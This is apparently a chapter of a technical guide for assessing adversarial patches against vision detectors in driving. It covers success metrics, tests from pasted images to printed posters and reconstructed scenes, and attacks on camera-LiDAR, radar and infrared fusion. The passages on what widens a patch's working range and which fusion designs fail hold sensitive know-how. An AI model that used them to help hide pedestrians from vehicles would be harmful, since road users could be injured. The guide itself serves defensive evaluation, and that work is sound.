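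An assessor can avoid both problems by counting people instead of images and assigning each box to at most one person. The assessor still needs to state the confidence threshold, because PASR includes only boxes that pass it.

Cao and colleagues justify the image-level count by citing safety rules such as the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which requires a 100% pass rate in its mandated test. But that test checks whether a car responds to a pedestrian, and a success rate on still photographs doesn't measure that.

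### What the control patch changes

The random patch in the table hid someone in 17% of images, so covering the person may account for part of every other figure in that column. The assessor measures this part by repeating each trial with a control patch. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* places its patches partly at random but fixes the random seed, so the images in two tests differ only in the patches' content.

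Let $a_i$ equal 1 if the model fails on image $i$ with the adversarial patch, and let $g_i$ equal 1 if it fails with the control patch. For $N$ images,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i \qquad \text{attack gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - g_i) \qquad \text{cASR} = \frac{\sum_i (1-g_i)\,a_i}{\sum_i (1-g_i)}$$

The conditional attack success rate (cASR), which Liang and colleagues introduced in a comparison of eleven models, counts only images that the model handles correctly under the control patch. Suppose a test on 1,000 images gives these results:

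| | Fails with adversarial patch | Passes with adversarial patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with grey patch | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Passes with grey patch | 520 | 280 | 800 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The raw success rate is 700/1,000, or 70%. The attack gain is 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points, and the cASR is 520/800, or 65%.

The 70% is the right figure for estimating how often the detector misses a person who carries this patch. A missed pedestrian is in the same danger whether the detector failed because of the pattern or because the patch covered part of the person. But this figure can't show that the pattern causes more misses than plain card would.

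The 50-point difference is how much more often the model fails with the adversarial patch than with the grey patch across the whole set. An assessor can also calculate this difference when the two sets of trials don't match one to one, as with separate drives past an adversarial patch and a grey one. Its disadvantage is that it can only be small for a model that already fails often with the grey patch. If another detector fails on 600 images with the grey patch, and the adversarial patch adds 260 failures among the other 400, the difference is only 26 points, although the cASR is again 65%.

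The cASR is therefore the better measure of how often the pattern causes failures when the detector can handle a plain patch. It requires the same images in both conditions, and it leaves out the 20 images on which the model failed only with the grey patch. It can also overstate the pattern's effect if the model's results are unstable. For example, if a white patch and a grey patch each caused failures in 20% of images, independently of each other, the white patch would have a cASR of 20% without any adversarial pattern. Measuring the cASR of a second plain patch shows how large this overstatement is.

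Each model's cASR is also calculated on its own set of images. In Liang and colleagues' test on 999 street photographs, MiniCPM-V 4.6 located the person behind the grey control patch in only 366. Its low cASR of 9.6% makes it look robust but excludes the 633 photographs on which it had already failed. The 366 may also be easier than the photographs on which other models were scored. An assessor who compares two models should report the number of images behind each cASR and recalculate it for the images in which both models locate the target under the control patch.

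### Missed frames and distance in video

In video, the longest run of missed frames shows how long the patch continuously hides a pedestrian from the detector. Cao and colleagues measured this with a phone recording 30 frames per second inside a car. The car drove at about 7 km/h towards a standing person, from 20 metres away down to zero. The person wore a chest patch printed on A4 paper.

| Patch | Longest run of missed frames | Duration |
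|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12 | 0.40 s |
| NAP | 5 | 0.17 s |
| T-SEA | 9 | 0.30 s |
| P³A | 69 | 2.30 s |

The detector reliably found the pedestrian at a confidence above 0.9 when a blank sheet was used as the control. A tracker that drops an object after 0.6 seconds without a detection, as in the earlier example, would have lost the pedestrian only with P³A. The evidence is limited because the paper gives one duration per patch and no repeat runs. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully control the background, the light or the car's exact position.

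The importance of a missed detection depends on the distance at which it occurs as well as how long it lasts. With P³A, the detector YOLO v4-tiny missed the person continuously for more than two seconds once the car was within 4 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds and would have needed to start braking at 21 metres. The result is more relevant to a car that is parking or moving off than to one in normal traffic, though what the car does also depends on the rest of the system.

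Speed also affects failure rates per frame. At 30 frames per second, a car moving at 7 km/h records about 15 frames per metre, and one moving at 50 km/h records about two. If the car slows down as it approaches, the frames from close range dominate the average. Dividing the approach into distance bands and counting approaches instead of frames is better. For each band, the assessor calculates the share of approaches in which a run of missed frames long enough to lose the pedestrian begins in that band, then subtracts the corresponding share for the control patch.

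Suppose the assessor drives towards the pedestrian 20 times with each patch and gets these results:

| Distance at which the run begins | Adversarial patch | Control patch | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 metres | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 points |
| 5–20 metres | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 points |
| Under 5 metres | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 50 points |

If each approach contains at most one such run, the adversarial patch succeeds in 18 of 20 approaches. But at 50 km/h, only the two runs that begin beyond 20 metres could delay the start of braking, and the control patch also caused one run beyond 20 metres. The last row would matter most for a car at walking pace.

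The measurement should begin at a distance where the detector reliably finds the pedestrian with the control patch. Further away, the pedestrian may be too small to detect with any patch, and those frames would lengthen the longest run of missed detections regardless of the pattern.

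## Testing printed patches across distance, angle and scene

A printed patch that hides a pedestrian when the camera is in one position may fail when the camera moves a metre to the side. The patch's operational envelope is the set of distances, angles and other viewing conditions in which it works. An assessor can map this envelope with several kinds of test, which differ in what the assessor can vary and how closely the images resemble those of a real print.

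| Test setting | What the assessor can vary | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into photographs | Size, position, rotation, brightness | The surface under the patch, the light falling on it, printing |
| Patch rendered onto real signs | The patch and its size | Printing, other views of the same sign |
| Simulator | Distance, angle, weather, time of day | Real surfaces, printing, a real camera |
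| Real scene reconstructed in 3D | Viewpoint, distance, zoom | Changes in light, printing, motion blur |
| Existing photographs of printed patches | Only the model under test | New patches, regular steps in distance and angle |
| Live trial | Patch, route, camera, time of day | Exact repeats, large numbers of trials |

### Patches on real road signs

The simplest test pastes the patch into a photograph at full brightness. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) measured how much this exaggerates the effect of an attack on road signs. Their benchmark contains 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, software estimates how it appears in the photograph and draws the patch to match, so the patches are digital.

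The drawing takes two steps. Four reference points on the sign's outline determine its perspective, and the software tilts the patch to match. It then adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast with

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the sign's 20th-percentile pixel value and $\alpha$ is the gap between its 20th and 80th percentiles. Suppose a sign stands in shade and these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. White areas of the patch then drop from 1.0 to 0.4 and black areas rise from 0 to 0.1. The patch keeps only 30% of its contrast.

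For comparison, Hingun and colleagues put patches on a standard drawing of each sign and pasted the result onto street photographs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on a version of the benchmark with 11 sign types. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, and the large one is two rectangles, each 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector | Small, drawn sign | Small, real sign | Large, drawn sign | Large, real sign |
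|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

Lighting accounted for more of the difference than perspective did. Without the brightness adjustment, the attack success rate was 23 points higher for YOLOF and 14 points higher for Faster R-CNN. The test on drawn signs also didn't predict which sign types were most vulnerable, so an assessor can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

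Part of the gap may come from the patches rather than the test. Hingun and colleagues optimised one set of patches on drawn signs and another on 50 real images per sign type, then tested each set in its own setting. Their real-world check is also limited. They photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch, and compared the corners and pixel values of the real and rendered patches. This comparison supports the realism of the renderings but doesn't show that a detector fails on the same images.

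The best placement for a patch can also differ between digital and printed tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested patches on and around vehicles seen from above. In digital tests, patches around the vehicle worked best and lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5% on average. When printed, patches on the vehicle worked best, so an assessor who chose one placement from the digital results would have printed the weaker one. Woo and Lee attribute the success of the printed on-vehicle patches to their consistent visibility.

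### Photographs of printed patches

The APRICOT collection shows what happens to patches in ordinary use. Braunegg and colleagues printed its 60 patches 10 inches across on matte card with a single model of printer. Twenty volunteers photographed them with their phones in public places. The researchers also pasted the same patches into photographs, which allows a direct comparison. When they tested patches on the detector they were made for, the share that produced the intended object fell sharply:

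| Detector | Pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |

Printing and photographing the patches seems to remove most of their effect, but the printed patches were also smaller. They usually covered about 2% of the image, while the pasted ones covered 5% to 25%. Among patches that covered less than 10% of the image, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 7% of pasted images and 15% of photographs. For this detector, patch size may therefore explain the whole drop in targeted success. It doesn't explain the drop in boxes of any class, from 80% to 41% in the same size group.

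The volunteers chose their own viewpoints, so coverage is uneven. Annotators judged 39.1% of the photographs to be nearly head-on and 59.5% to be at an angle of 5 to 45 degrees. Only 15 of the 1,011 photographs show a patch at more than 45 degrees. None of those patches made the detector it was designed for report the intended object, but with so few photographs the true rate could be as high as 18%. The distances are also short. If a phone takes 12-megapixel photographs with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a 10-inch patch fills 2% of the image from about 1.5 metres away.

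APRICOT is still useful for checking whether a detector reacts to real printed patches at all, and for testing software that looks for patches. Different photographers took the pictures of its six development patches and its 54 test patches, so a developer who tunes on the first group can test on unfamiliar scenes. Liu and colleagues added the exact outline of each patch, so such software can be scored pixel by pixel. But the patches target three detectors from 2019 or earlier, so a low success rate on a newer detector mainly shows that these patches don't transfer to it.

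### Identical scenes in a simulator

In a simulator, the assessor can change the patch and keep everything else the same. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used CARLA in *PADetBench* to compare 20 published attacks on vehicle and person detection. For each attack, they rendered 7,200 images covering every combination of three objects, ten weather conditions, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations.

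Besides 20 sets of images with attacks, the evaluation used two sets without an attack and two with random noise, in each case one for vehicles and one for people. It ran 48 detectors on each of these 24 sets in one main test and six smaller tests of single factors such as weather or distance, which gives 24 × 48 × 7 = 8,064 evaluation groups. A small test with traffic signs brings the totals to 23 attacks and 8,256 groups.

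Attacks on vehicles lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50%, while attacks on people lowered it by less than 20%. Success rates for individual attacks on vehicles ranged from under 20% to over 70%. Most attacks had little effect on recent detectors such as the YOLO series and RTMDet, but a detector's accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict its robustness.

The success rate in this benchmark is one minus the ratio of the detector's score under attack to its score on clean images. It therefore includes any damage that random noise would also cause. The noise control shows how large this part can be. Here is the AP for vehicles in per cent, where ACTIVE is a camouflage pattern and one of the strongest attacks:

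| Detector | Normal car | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 83.0 | 47.7 | 23.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |

For ATSS, ACTIVE has a success rate of 72% by this measure, but random noise reaches 43%. For YOLOv8, the optimised pattern lowers AP by only three points more than noise does.

The results for people are harder to interpret. Some patterns made people easier to detect than ordinary clothes did, perhaps because the patterns are so conspicuous. Lian and colleagues suggest that flat patches suit only a narrow range of views, whereas the stronger vehicle attacks accounted for the vehicle's 3D shape during optimisation. They also note that their detectors are newer than those the attacks targeted. The low rates therefore reflect both a narrow range of effective views and poor transfer, and don't measure how well a patch optimised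 for one of these 48 detectors would work.

Weather and distance affect how well a patch works. When Lian and colleagues excluded rain, snow, fog, darkness and distant views, several attacks on YOLOv7 became notably more effective. An average over ten kinds of weather can understate the risk from a patch that works well on dry days, because the attacker can wait for a dry day.

### Putting a fixed patch into a reconstructed scene

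*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs a real place in 3D and moves a virtual camera through it. This shows the place from many positions, whereas a photograph shows a real street from only one and a simulator's streets are artificial.

The reconstruction uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns many photographs of the clean scene into a cloud of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and opacity. Projecting the blobs onto a virtual camera produces an image from a new viewpoint.

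Yuan and Zhang then choose one photograph, the anchor view, and use an existing attack to optimise a patch for it. The patch stays fixed from then on. They have to place it in the 3D scene using only this image, but many 3D arrangements would look right from the anchor view and wrong from anywhere else. For example, the patch could float in front of a stop sign or spill onto the wall behind it.

Their method recolours the blobs that already form the sign's surface and adds new ones to reproduce the fine detail. Two losses control the result in the anchor view:

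$$L_{\text{patch}} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,|I(p)-I^{\star}(p)|}{\sum_p M(p)} \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{\sum_p (1-M(p))\,|I(p)-I^{0}(p)|}{\sum_p (1-M(p))}$$

$I$ is the rendered image of the edited scene, $I^{\star}$ is the photograph with the digital patch, and $I^0$ is the rendered image of the clean scene. As before, the mask $M$ marks the pixels under the patch. The first loss makes the patch match the original pattern, and the second keeps its surroundings unchanged.

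Further constraints keep the patch in place from other viewpoints. The software renders the scene from additional positions and penalises any change outside the area where the patch should appear. It also fits a plane to the front of the object, places the new blobs on it and limits how far they can move from the plane. The patch needs the new blobs to show detail. Without them, its average colour error rose from 0.127 to 0.333.

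Once the patch is in the scene, the assessor can render it from many viewpoints and run the model on each image. If $\theta$ describes a viewing condition and $S(\theta)$ equals 1 when the attack succeeds, the operational envelope is

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta : S(\theta) = 1\}$$

where $\Theta$ contains all the conditions tested. Yuan and Zhang vary nine quantities. Three describe which way the camera points, three its position relative to the object, and three its zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image. They test 91 values of each with three noise variants, which gives 2,457 views per scene.

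### The check against printed patches

Yuan and Zhang tested their reconstructions against real prints in seven scenes. Three contained a road sign (stop, slow or speed limit), and the other four each contained a book, a binder, a laptop or an envelope. They attached a printed patch to each object, photographed it from many positions and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same positions, averaging about 305 images per scene.

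They also tried a simpler method for comparison, which warped the flat patch to suit each view and pasted it onto a rendered image of the clean scene. The attack was a success if the model gave the attacker's chosen label. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
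| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

The reconstruction was clearly better than pasting at predicting how the printed patch would perform. Close up and at angles beyond 45 degrees, the printed patch almost never worked, and the reconstruction reproduced this. Pasting predicted success in 60% of cases, probably because the pasted pattern stayed more legible than a real print seen from the side.

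The agreement on the overall average is much less informative. The pasted patch overestimated the success rate by only 6.5 points overall, but its error averaged 19 points across the eight rows, because overestimates in two rows partly cancelled underestimates in the other six. The reconstruction's error was 0.7 points overall and averaged 6.3 points per row. Most of the per-row error came from distances over 3 metres, where the reconstruction overestimated the success rate by about 70% in relative terms. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more at these distances because the object covers few pixels.

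The average also depends on how many photographs were taken from each position. A rate of 0.19% requires more than 500 photographs, so the row for close, oblique views probably contains about a quarter of the total. With fewer photographs from those views, the printed patch's average would have been higher.

The angle has no consistent effect in the table either. Beyond 45 degrees, the printed patch failed within a metre but succeeded in 67% of cases at 1 to 3 metres. These results may differ because the two rows contain different mixtures of objects, such as books in one and road signs in the other. An assessor who repeats this check should therefore report the number of images and the results for each object.

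Equal success rates within a row do not prove that the method predicts individual results. If the printed patch succeeds in 50 of 100 views and the rendered one succeeds only in the other 50, both rates are 50%, but the two patches disagree on every view. Counting how often the matched pairs agree would reveal this disagreement.

The match with printed patches doesn't directly validate the detection results, because the check used an image classifier and an attack aimed at a particular wrong label. Yuan and Zhang then used the same method to study hiding attacks on the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. These attacks have to suppress every box around the object, and a small rendering error might affect them differently.

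This matters most for Yuan and Zhang's 28 driving scenes from the Waymo data set, where the targets are roadside traffic signs. A car's camera is normally more than 3 metres from such a sign, and errors in the classifier check were largest at those distances. Yuan and Zhang say they rely mainly on near and medium distances, but an assessor who wants driving results would need a new check with the detector itself, a printed patch and realistic distances.

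### The shape of the envelope

In 59 object scenes from another data set, CO3D, targeted attacks on classifiers worked best near the anchor view and weakened quickly as the camera moved away from it. Attacks that only had to cause some error, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views. Rotating the camera around its own viewing axis had little effect because the patch kept its size and shape in the image. Moving the camera sideways or farther away, or zooming out, affected the attacks much more.

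In the driving scenes, the envelopes were lopsided because the car passes the sign on one side. Moving the camera one way makes the sign more oblique, and moving it the other way makes it less oblique. The two detectors also differed on the same views. A test from one position could give the same result for both, even though one is vulnerable over a much longer stretch of road.

Most of these sweeps change one quantity at a time, so they do not necessarily show what happens when distance and angle increase together. The combination matters, because in the printed test a steep angle had an entirely different effect at under 1 metre than at 1 to 3 metres.

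The conditions under which a patch works also depend on the scene. When Yuan and Zhang moved patches to other scenes with the same kind of object, for example from one book to another, the targeted success rate fell almost to the rate without a patch. They had optimised each patch for a single anchor view, so this result is only weak evidence about patches trained on many scenes.

### Which design choices widened it

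Yuan and Zhang compared patches made with different settings, using targeted attacks on classifiers in the CO3D scenes. Optimising over random views with EOT was the only technique that widened the envelope substantially:

| EOT setting | Views per step | Rotation | Scale | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anchor view only | None | None | Almost no success away from the anchor view |
| Weak | 4 | up to 5° | 0.95–1.05 | Slightly wider |
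| Strong | 8 | up to 20° | 0.7–1.25 | Much wider |
| Very strong | 16 | up to 30° | 0.6–1.4 | About the same as strong |

Applying geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective during training provided nearly all of the benefit across viewing angles. Patches trained only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, hardly worked in other views. Combining all of these changes helped somewhat across distances. The APRICOT patches are consistent with this. Braunegg and colleagues included rotation and scale but not shear in their optimisation, and targeted attacks succeeded less often as the angle grew.

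Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at some distances and angles. Round and square patches performed about equally. Limiting the strength of the pattern hardly narrowed the range of conditions in which patches worked, so an attacker may be able to make a patch less conspicuous without making it much less effective.

The terms for printable colours and smoothness made little difference either, although more smoothness helped slightly. These comparisons used rendered scenes rather than printed patches, so they show only that the two terms don't weaken the pattern much. It remains unclear whether the terms help the pattern survive a real printer.

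For an assessor, the EOT result is mainly a warning that a test attack may be too weak. A patch's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the optimisation is centred on 15 metres, a scale range of 0.7 to 1.25 covers distances from about 12 to 21 metres. As a car approaches from 30 metres to 5 metres, the patch's scale increases from 0.5 to 3. A patch trained on the narrower range may fail at 5 metres even though a better one would succeed, so the optimisation should cover at least the range of the test.

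### A grid for printed tests

Suppose the assessor wants to know whether a printed roadside poster can hide a pedestrian from a car. The factors to test could be these:

| Factor | Levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 m | Includes the distance at which the car has to brake |
| Angle | Poster facing the traffic, turned 30° and turned 60° | Covers bus shelters and walls as well as billboards |
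| Light | Overcast, direct sun, night with headlights | Changes the contrast and may cause glare |
| Camera | The system's own camera and a second unit | Exposure, lens and compression can vary |
| Printer | Two printers, with the same paper | Colours differ between printers |
| Pattern | Adversarial patch and control patch | Separates the effect of the pattern from that of the poster |

Testing at different distances requires no extra drives, because each approach passes through all three distance bands. The viewing angle changes during the approach, so the assessor needs to record it. A poster that faces the traffic 4 metres to the side of the camera's path appears at 8 degrees from 30 metres and at 39 degrees from 5 metres. A given poster position will therefore produce no data for some cells of the grid, and the assessor should leave those cells blank instead of entering a success rate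 of zero.

Testing every combination is expensive. Three angles, three kinds of light, two cameras, two printers and two patterns make 72 combinations, and testing each with 20 approaches would take 1,440 drives. A simulator or a reconstructed scene can help the assessor choose which angles to test, but only after the assessor has compared its results with those from printed patches for individual combinations.

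The tests can also proceed in stages. The first stage uses one kind of light, one camera and one printer, and makes 20 approaches for each angle and pattern, or 120 in total. The second stage uses the angle with the largest attack gain and changes one other factor at a time. Testing two more kinds of light, a second camera and a second printer adds 160 approaches. Changing one factor at a time may miss effects that occur only in combination, such as glare from one printer's ink in direct sun, so a few spot checks of combinations are worthwhile.

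Twenty approaches per cell are enough to show roughly where the patch works, but not to pass a detector. If the pedestrian never disappears in 20 independent approaches, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%. For a limit of 5%, the assessor needs 59 new approaches without a disappearance, all in the worst combination found. For each repeat, the assessor should put the poster up again and make a new approach, preferably in another street with another pedestrian.

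The report should give the result and the number of approaches for each combination of distance, angle and scene. If it also gives an average, it has to state the weights. Equal weights suit a comparison between two detectors, but they can understate the risk from an attacker who chooses the conditions. For example, a poster that works only on sunny afternoons would have a low average, but an attacker could choose to use it only then.

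## Systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, radar or infrared

LiDAR and radar can still detect a pedestrian whom a patch hides from the camera, so many researchers regard a second sensor as a defence in itself. Cheng, Choi and colleagues tested this assumption in *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023).

The protection from a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two detectors' outputs. Suppose a patch makes the camera's detector miss a pedestrian in 90% of approaches, while a separate LiDAR detector misses her in 2%, independently of the camera. If the car brakes when either detector reports her, it fails to brake for her in 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%, of approaches. If it brakes only when both detect her, it fails in 1 − 0.10 × 0.98, or 90.2%. However, under the first rule, a patch that makes the camera's detector report a pedestrian who isn't there can stop the car on its own.

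Many recent networks learn from training data how much weight to give each sensor instead of following such a rule, so examining their design does not reveal the weighting.

### Where the signals meet

Engineers usually distinguish types of fusion by the point at which the system merges its sensor data:

| Type | What the system merges | How a camera error can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Early, or data-level | Information from one sensor with the input of another, such as image features attached to LiDAR points | The LiDAR points carry wrong information into the detector |
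| Feature-level | Features, the arrays of numbers that separate networks compute from the image and the LiDAR points | The detector works from features that already contain the error |
| Late, or decision-level | Lists of objects from separate detectors | The merging rule determines whether the error matters |

Papers name fusion designs differently. Cheng and colleagues, for example, use "early fusion" for both data-level and feature-level designs, so an assessor should record what the system merges as well as the design's name.

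Cheng and colleagues use a small example to show how an error spreads in feature-level fusion. A layer combines two camera features $a_j$ and three LiDAR features $b_j$ into fused features

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2} w_{i,j}\,a_j + \sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{i,2+j}\,b_j$$

where the $w$ are learned weights. If a patch changes $a_1$ by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes $c_i + w_{i,1}\Delta$. The LiDAR features are all still correct, but every fused feature that gives $a_1$ some weight is now wrong.

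With made-up numbers, the error can outweigh a correct LiDAR signal. Suppose a network turns one camera feature $a$ and one LiDAR feature $b$ into the detection score

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2a+1.5b-2)}}$$

When a pedestrian is in view, the camera and LiDAR features both equal 1 and the score is 0.82. If fog reduces the camera feature to 0, the score falls to 0.38, which still passes a threshold of 0.3. If a patch lowers the camera feature to −1, the score falls to 0.08, even though the LiDAR feature still equals 1. A corrupted camera can therefore do more harm than a missing one, and a test that only switches the camera off won't reveal this.

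### A camera patch against six camera-LiDAR networks

Two results gave good reason to expect a camera patch to fail against fusion networks. LiDAR-only versions of several of these networks score almost as well as the full versions. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to one sensor at a time, noise in the LiDAR data reduced performance much more than noise in the images.

The researchers attacked six 3D object detection networks, five with feature-level fusion and one (PointAugmenting) with data-level fusion. For comparison, they included BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. The data came from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from cars with six cameras, a roof-mounted LiDAR and radar. The attacker had white-box access and changed only the camera images.

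The method first looks for places where a patch would work. It optimises a perturbation over the whole image, together with a mask $M$ that sets how strongly the perturbation appears at each point. The loss is $L_{adv} + \lambda L_{mask}$, where $L_{adv}$ is the mean squared detection score and $L_{mask}$ is the mean squared value of the mask. The second term darkens the mask wherever changing the image helps the attacker little, so the sensitive areas stay bright. Cheng and colleagues call the network object-sensitive if the mask is on average more than three times as bright on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

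The method then optimises an ordinary patch for a fixed position, drawing it in each frame as the camera would see it. An assessor can use the first stage to choose patch positions, but not to measure how often an attack succeeds. This stage takes about 12 hours of computing per network.

In the first test, the patch lay on the road, 7 metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light, and measured 2 by 2.5 metres. Cheng and colleagues optimised it on the first 245 frames of the scene and tested it on the other 245. The table gives scores in per cent:

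| Network | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch | Pedestrian AP, no patch | Pedestrian AP, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4 | 35.3 | 99.0 | 24.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6 | 55.3 | 98.9 | 33.7 |
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 51.9 | 51.4 | 65.0 | 60.5 |

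Only the two globally sensitive networks failed. The camera-only network lost almost no performance, so LiDAR did not account for the difference between the robust and vulnerable networks.

In the second test, a 1 by 1 metre patch covered about a ninth of the back of the car ahead. The six fusion networks' average score for that car fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and none of them kept an average above 0.3, the threshold for counting a detection. Their results for other objects hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues report average scores rather than the share of frames in which the network missed the car, so the failure conditions from earlier sections can't be applied directly. They also used a car with no patch as the baseline, rather than one with a control patch.

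The likely cause of global sensitivity is the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features. Both BEVFusion networks use Swin, a transformer, while most of the object-sensitive ones use ResNet, a convolutional network that draws on less of the surrounding image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet backbone, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This agrees with Nakka and Salzmann's finding that segmentation networks using more context are more vulnerable to distant attacks. However, the evidence for the retrained network comes from a sensitivity map rather than a new attack, and a ResNet backbone didn't protect any network from the patch on the car.

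The patch on the road works mainly at close range. A larger patch of 3 by 5 metres lowered BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 metres, but by only 9% at 9.5 metres and 0.3% at 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop, so this patch is mainly a danger at junctions and in car parks. The patch on the car worked from farther away. In a simulator, it lowered DeepInteraction's score for the target from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 metres, although a patch half as wide and half as high barely lowered the score at that distance.

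Cheng and colleagues also printed the road patch and photographed it with three people standing nearby. They replaced the front images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs but kept the original LiDAR data, in which other pedestrians stood in similar places. BEVFusion-PKU's average score for the three people was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. This is good evidence that the pattern still works when printed, but the experiment didn't test the whole sensor system because the LiDAR never scanned the printed patch or the people beside it. A full test has to record data from both sensors on the same drive.

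The 2023 study tested networks from about 2022. It disproves the general claim that adding LiDAR stops patch attacks on the camera, but current networks need to be tested separately.

### Camera and radar

Radar measures distance and speed, even in fog and darkness, but returns far fewer points than LiDAR. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks on nuScenes. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image. Zhou and colleagues class DORN as late fusion, although it merges features rather than lists of objects.

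Of the eight camera perturbations, three are ordinary blurs (Gaussian, median and bilateral), four imitate motion blur (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational), and one imitates an extra lens in front of the camera, so none is a patch. The three radar perturbations give the points wrong distances, add ghost points or remove real ones. Zhou and colleagues perturbed one sensor at a time and didn't optimise any perturbation against a particular network.

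This table shows the relative change at the strongest setting of four perturbations. For the detectors, it is the change in mAP, and for the other networks, the change in mean absolute distance error:

| Network | Vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 50% ghost points added | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −25% | −4% | −2% | −3% |
| CRN | −25% | −8% | −7% | −3% |
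| RC-PDA | +175% | +21% | +2% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | +412% | +13% | +2% | +3% |
| DORN | +333% | +17% | +1% | +2% |

Relative changes are safer to compare than raw scores because the clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests. CRN's clean mAP, for example, is 47.3% in one and 57.5% in the other. RC-PDA also appears twice in the camera results with different clean errors, and the table uses the version closer to the radar test.

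The 25% loss may understate the damage to detection because Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera's images. RADIANT's mAP fell to almost exactly 27.1% or 27.2% under six of the eight camera perturbations, and to 27.0% under a seventh, the lens perturbation. If the score covers all six cameras, we would expect it to level off like this when detection collapses in the front view and continues normally in the other five. A breakdown of mAP by camera would show whether this happened.

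Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detectors are comparatively robust to the radar perturbations they tested. Removing 70% of the radar points lowers mAP by only 3%, which also suggests that radar adds little to the detectors' results. Radar is therefore unlikely to help them detect a pedestrian whom a patch has hidden from the camera.

According to Zhou and colleagues, detectors that combine a camera with radar commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If a patch suppressed the proposal for a pedestrian, the system would also discard the pedestrian's radar points. The study doesn't test this because it used blur, which damages the whole image, whereas a patch can target one object. An assessor would have to repeat the experiment with patches and control patches.

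### One object that works in visible light and infrared

Ordinary ink has little effect on an infrared image, so an attacker who wants to hide from both visible-light and infrared cameras needs an object whose physical properties affect both images.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) based the attack in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* on the patch's shape. They cut pieces of aerogel, a white insulating material, and fastened them to a person's clothes. The pieces look white to an ordinary camera and block body heat from an infrared one, so the same outline appears in both images.

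Their search moves points along the outline and needs only the detectors' scores. It has to prevent the patch from becoming excellent in one image and useless in the other. For each detector, it measures progress towards failure as

$$d = \frac{s_0 - s}{s_0 - t}$$

where $s_0$ is the person's score without the patch, $s$ the score with it and $t$ the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the patch lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.8, progress is 0.5. The search then improves whichever detector has made less progress. In digital tests on 120 image pairs, both detectors missed the person in 73.3% of cases. When the search used the sum of the two values instead, this fell to 50.8%.

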